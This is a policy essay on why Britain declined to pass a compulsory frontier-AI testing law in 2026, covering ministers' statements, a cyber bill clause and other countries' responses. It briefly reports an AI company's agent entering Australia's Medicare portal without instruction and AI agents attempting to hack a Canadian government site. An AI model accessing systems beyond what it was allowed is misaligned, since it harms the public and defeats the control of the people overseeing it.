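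Labour's first King's Speech was already vaguer about an AI law than the party's manifesto, as Jones (2026) recalls in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*. The second speech did not mention such a law.

The government left the bill out before most of the year's incidents became public, so the omission shows what it wanted when few voters were thinking about dangerous AI. Growth was clearly one reason, and political weakness was probably another. Jones describes Starmer as facing his sternest test yet, and a prime minister in that position had little to gain from reopening the quarrel over copyright. He left office in July with compulsory testing still unfinished, two years after his party promised it.

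### Burnham's approach

Burnham gave the AI minister a seat in the cabinet and made AI a central subject of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. He wanted to negotiate a global AI agreement and presented Britain as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*.

His ministers were less sure about a British law. At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass people and escape their control. He argued that the country lacked the electricity and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought Narayan had overstated the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer who trains on unlicensed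 works, but the law does not ban training frontier models.

A larger weakness in Narayan's argument is that Britain can be harmed by a dangerous model built abroad. The agent that entered the Medicare portal belonged to an American company, and a rule about training models in Australia would not have stopped it.

Narayan sounded readier to act on 12 October, when he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". In the speech, published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he said that no country could meet these challenges alone, partly because developers now release increasingly capable models for anyone to download. He also recalled the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little, he said, because the state lacked the means to enforce them. This is a good argument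 for building up AISI's expertise. But the inspectors of 1833 had a legal right to enter a mill, whereas AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

By the end of November the government had committed a good deal of money and effort to AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) mentions a new cabinet committee on AI, with Burnham in the chair, and another £500 million for testing frontier models, defending against cyberattacks, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham also proposed four "guardrails" for the G20 to adopt as a Manchester Compact:

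1. People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third guardrails resemble what a British law on frontier models might require. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but he did not propose to compel them. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called in September for a comprehensive AI law with duties proportionate to the risk. In its reply of 20 November, the government stressed the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter.

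### A power over AI companies in the cyber bill

The government did take one step towards binding rules in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, although the bill is not mainly about AI. It tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends those rules to data centres, and requires the organisations it covers to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

Several politicians saw a chance to add AI to the UK's cyber bill. The Labour MP Alex Sobel's amendment, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, would have given ministers emergency powers to use if an AI system running in a data centre helped to compromise other computer systems, whether or not the AI was acting on its own. By early September, ministers themselves were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security, as Howse (2026)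 reports in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*.

In mid-October the British government proposed adding a clause to a bill. If an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, the model's developer could count as one of its critical suppliers, even if the developer is abroad. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems, require it to test its models and punish it for refusing. This account comes from a critic, Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Smith accepts that government should reduce the risks but objects that ministers introduced such broad powers at the last stage for substantial amendments. Members of the House of Lords already had a related worry about the bill. Lord Clement-Jones proposed removing a power that would let ministers change how Parliament scrutinises codes of practice (UK Parliament,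 *Third Marshalled List of Amendments*, 2026).

The clause is some evidence that Britain responded to the incidents. As Smith describes it, the clause would also apply to foreign developers, which is hard to reconcile with the government's later insistence that no single country could regulate them. The most likely explanation is that the clause lets ministers decide whether to use the power. A company has less reason to keep its models out of Britain if it expects ministers to use the power only rarely than if it faces a compulsory test before every release. Ministers could therefore prepare for an emergency without confronting their suppliers.

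On 30 November the government was promising to pass the bill, but Burnham acknowledged that it did not fully address the wider problems of AI.

### The ten gaps

On 18 November, 12 days before Burnham's statement, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's protection against dangerous AI. Seven of its 11 members, including the chair, Liam Byrne, belonged to the governing party. The government had a partial answer to at least five of the gaps.

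| Gap identified by the committee | Closest government measure | Would it bind AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | New standards from AISI, for discussion in the G20 | No |
| No legal power to gain access to models | The October clause in the cyber bill | Yes, but apparently only as critical suppliers |
| No independent verification of safety claims | One of Burnham's four guardrails | No |
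| No compulsory reporting of incidents | 24-hour reporting in the cyber bill | Mainly binds essential services and their IT providers |
| No power to restrict or halt a model's use | Powers that ministers were considering in September | Undecided |

The other five gaps concern models that companies use internally before release, safety evidence before release, models that nobody can recall once people have downloaded them, compensation for victims, and protection for whistleblowers.

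The committee also argued that a safety law would help growth. It cited an estimate from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI could raise British productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year. At the top of that range, the economy would be up to £400 billion larger after ten years. The committee argued that Britain would get these gains only if people trusted AI, and that the recent incidents had damaged trust. The OECD's figures can't settle whether this is right, because they don't measure how much of the gain depends on trust. But weak growth did not have to lead the government towards lighter rules, since a minister who wanted a safety law could have defended it on economic grounds.

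### Reynolds and the fear of losing access

On 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, called on developers to let independent researchers examine advanced models before release. She compared this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines. She also put worldwide spending on AI at more than £2 trillion a year, about 25,000 times AISI's annual budget of £80 million, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

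The next day Reynolds gave the BBC his warning about losing access to frontier models and rejected compulsory testing. He did not dispute that the risks were real, but he thought dealing with them was "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

Reynolds may have meant that companies would keep their products out of Britain. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI showing that companies had already delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith presents the figures as a warning against regulation, but they can also support the opposite conclusion. The EU has binding duties on frontier developers and Britain has none, yet their rates differ by only four percentage points. Even if European law caused that whole difference, 89 percent of releases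 still reached the EU on time.

The comparison does not prove Reynolds wrong. The EU is a much larger market, so a company has more reason to accept its rules. Every release also counts equally in the percentages, though missing one leading model for a few months could matter more than missing several minor ones.

Officials also feared that a testing law, though meant to secure early access to American tools, would make AISI lose the access it already received voluntarily. That loss would do more damage than a delayed product. AISI had recently found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours, according to Constantin, and the government would want to know such a thing before criminals could use the tools.

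A third possibility is that the American government would retaliate by restricting model exports or security cooperation. Reynolds described the AI race as largely a competition between the United States and China, but neither Constantin nor Business Quarter reports that he mentioned such a threat.

The incidents added to all these fears. As attackers began to use AI, Britain needed the best models to find its own weaknesses first. In October researchers using OpenAI's tools discovered a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites. Britain had no comparable model that could have found it. Each new incident therefore strengthened the case for a law, but also showed what Britain would lose if American companies reacted badly to one.

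This helps to explain why renewed attention to safety changed so little in British law. It may also explain why Britain, despite having one of the best-known safety institutes, was more hesitant than Australia, which also depends on American models. AISI's early access was a privilege that Britain could lose, and Australia had less access of that kind.

Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, and the European figures give him some support. Reynolds also rejected calls to slow AI down and calls to test it as if they were the same, but Labour's planned testing bill would hardly have slowed anyone. Companies might object strongly to a law that limited their pace and still accept compulsory testing. Reynolds's answer is good evidence that ministers feared losing access, but weaker evidence that a modest testing law would have caused the loss.

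### Companies that asked for rules

OpenAI called for British legislation in September, although at the time of the Paris summit in 2025 it had been telling Europe to loosen its rules. This change does not fit a simple account in which companies lobby and governments obey. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, went further and outlined legislation with compulsory risk assessments and outside testing. Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, appeared on the same BBC programme as Reynolds and said that companies should pause AI training altogether.

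If company opposition had been the main obstacle to a British law, that obstacle should have shrunk in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI was asking for a law and ministers could have quoted it in support of a bill. The fear that a law would drive away frontier developers was also harder to justify when one of the most important of them wanted one.

The two can be reconciled in several ways. OpenAI may have wanted a milder law than its critics had in mind, and companies often support legislation in general and then oppose particular clauses. OpenAI also did not speak for the whole industry. Google and Meta stayed out of the voluntary agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in Paris that November, and a minister could reasonably worry about the companies that had not asked for rules.

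OpenAI's change of position also weakens the evidence against an older theory that the largest developers want regulation to keep out smaller rivals. But the theory does not help to explain British policy, because the government declined to give OpenAI any advantage it may have been seeking.

Lobbying may still have mattered indirectly. Two days before his statement, Burnham telephoned Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and asked what they were seeing in their research and what governments should do. He planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI soon afterwards. These calls show how far ministers relied on the companies for information about the technology they might regulate, even when the companies were not asking for anything.

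### American policy in 2026

The American government showed little sign of accepting common rules during the year. On 22 September Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI. That month, American officials urged other countries to keep new regulation to a minimum.

The administration did cooperate on security. Hours after Trump spoke, Burnham told the same assembly that Britain was developing an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure. Stan (2026) notes in *'Rise to this moment'* that he gave no details. The partnership gave Britain another reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington, although nothing suggests that the United States made it conditional on British AI policy.

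Burnham's plan gave the American position more weight because he wanted G20 agreement before any British AI law. The G20 includes the United States and works by consensus, so Trump could hold up the British law by blocking that agreement. Burnham may have thought his guardrails were mild enough for Trump to accept, since they are principles and standards rather than a scheme of control. He also recognised that the world could not wait until November 2027 to act, and the government kept open the option of moving earlier, but he set no date for a British bill.

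### The other allies

| Government | Decision | Date in 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Delay to the AI Act's high-risk duties | June | In force |
| Canada | Bill on chatbot companies | June | Binding if Parliament passes it |
| France, Canada and four other countries | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 9 November | Voluntary |
| Australia | Plan for rules on frontier developers | 10 November | Binding once Parliament legislates |
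| Japan | Outline of penalties for its AI law | November | Binding if adopted |

Australia best supports the view that attention made a difference. It returned to binding rules while Trump was still in office and its economic worries were unresolved. Its prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Ministers announced the rules about two months after learning of the breach.

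The kind of incident may have mattered as much as the publicity. In Australia, an identifiable company's agent had entered a government system without anyone telling it to, so a duty on developers was an obvious response. In Britain, unknown attackers had apparently used AI against a ministry, so better cyber defences were at least as obvious a response as a duty on developers. If an OpenAI agent had carried out the British attack, Reynolds might have found compulsory testing harder to reject.

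Australia has not yet faced the problem he described. Companies may threaten to delay releasing their models once they see the text of its legislation. If Australia passes the law and keeps its access to the models, the British argument will look much weaker.

Canada's return to binding rules began too early for the autumn's incidents to explain it. The government introduced its chatbot bill in June, more than three months before reports that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. Canada depends more heavily on American trade than Britain does, but it kept the bill after American officials called for restraint. Fear of Washington evidently did not prevent every new duty on American AI companies. Those companies may also have found a chatbot bill less threatening than control over the release of frontier models.

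The timing of Japan's November outline fits the return of attention to safety, although the country was already reconsidering how much voluntary rules could achieve. South Korea had less to reverse because its law was in force. The law's promised grace period lasts until at least 22 January 2027, and extending it after a year of incidents would suggest that business complaints still outweighed safety.

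The EU adopted its delay in June, before Anthropic's first disclosure and before the Medicare breach became known, so the vote, like the King's Speech in Britain, is evidence of priorities before attention returned to safety. The later dates still stood in December. Restoring the old ones would have required another law, and the technical standards would still have been missing. The argument for growth also persisted in Brussels, where an EU envoy warned in late November that Europe had only 12 to 18 months to catch up in AI, according to a headline in The Straits Times.

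The Paris Call shows how much governments could agree on without the United States. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), six countries and ten companies promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed. France sponsored the agreement even though it had played down safety fears at its own summit in 2025 and still had a national champion, Mistral, to protect. However, the promises were voluntary and placed little burden on Mistral.

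### Why attention was not enough

The clearest evidence comes from Britain, where the government declined to propose a testing law both before and after attention to AI safety returned. In May few people were demanding one. By December the prime minister, the head of MI6 and AISI had all warned of serious danger, and a committee with a Labour majority had asked for legislation, so lack of attention cannot explain the second refusal. Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister in the meantime, which complicates the comparison, but he was more worried about AI than Starmer had appeared to be, so the change should have made a law more likely.

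The fear of losing American models best explains that refusal. Reynolds gave it as his reason, officials had a similar fear about AISI, and the government chose measures that did not put access at risk, such as spending and diplomacy. The October clause is a partial exception, though it did not require ministers to use the power. Trump's hostility to common rules added to the problem, because it meant Britain had to either legislate almost alone or wait.

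Concern about growth had become a weaker obstacle to regulation by December. It had shaped the King's Speech in May, but in December Reynolds did not base his case on the cost of regulation to British companies, and MPs were using growth as an argument for safety. Growth and access to American models are not entirely separate concerns, since British businesses buy those models and would suffer if they lost them.

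Attention to the incidents still led to many changes that did not require American consent. It brought safety back into official language, raised spending on testing and defence, and probably helped produce the Australian plan. It had the least effect where a government had to compel the foreign companies it relied on.
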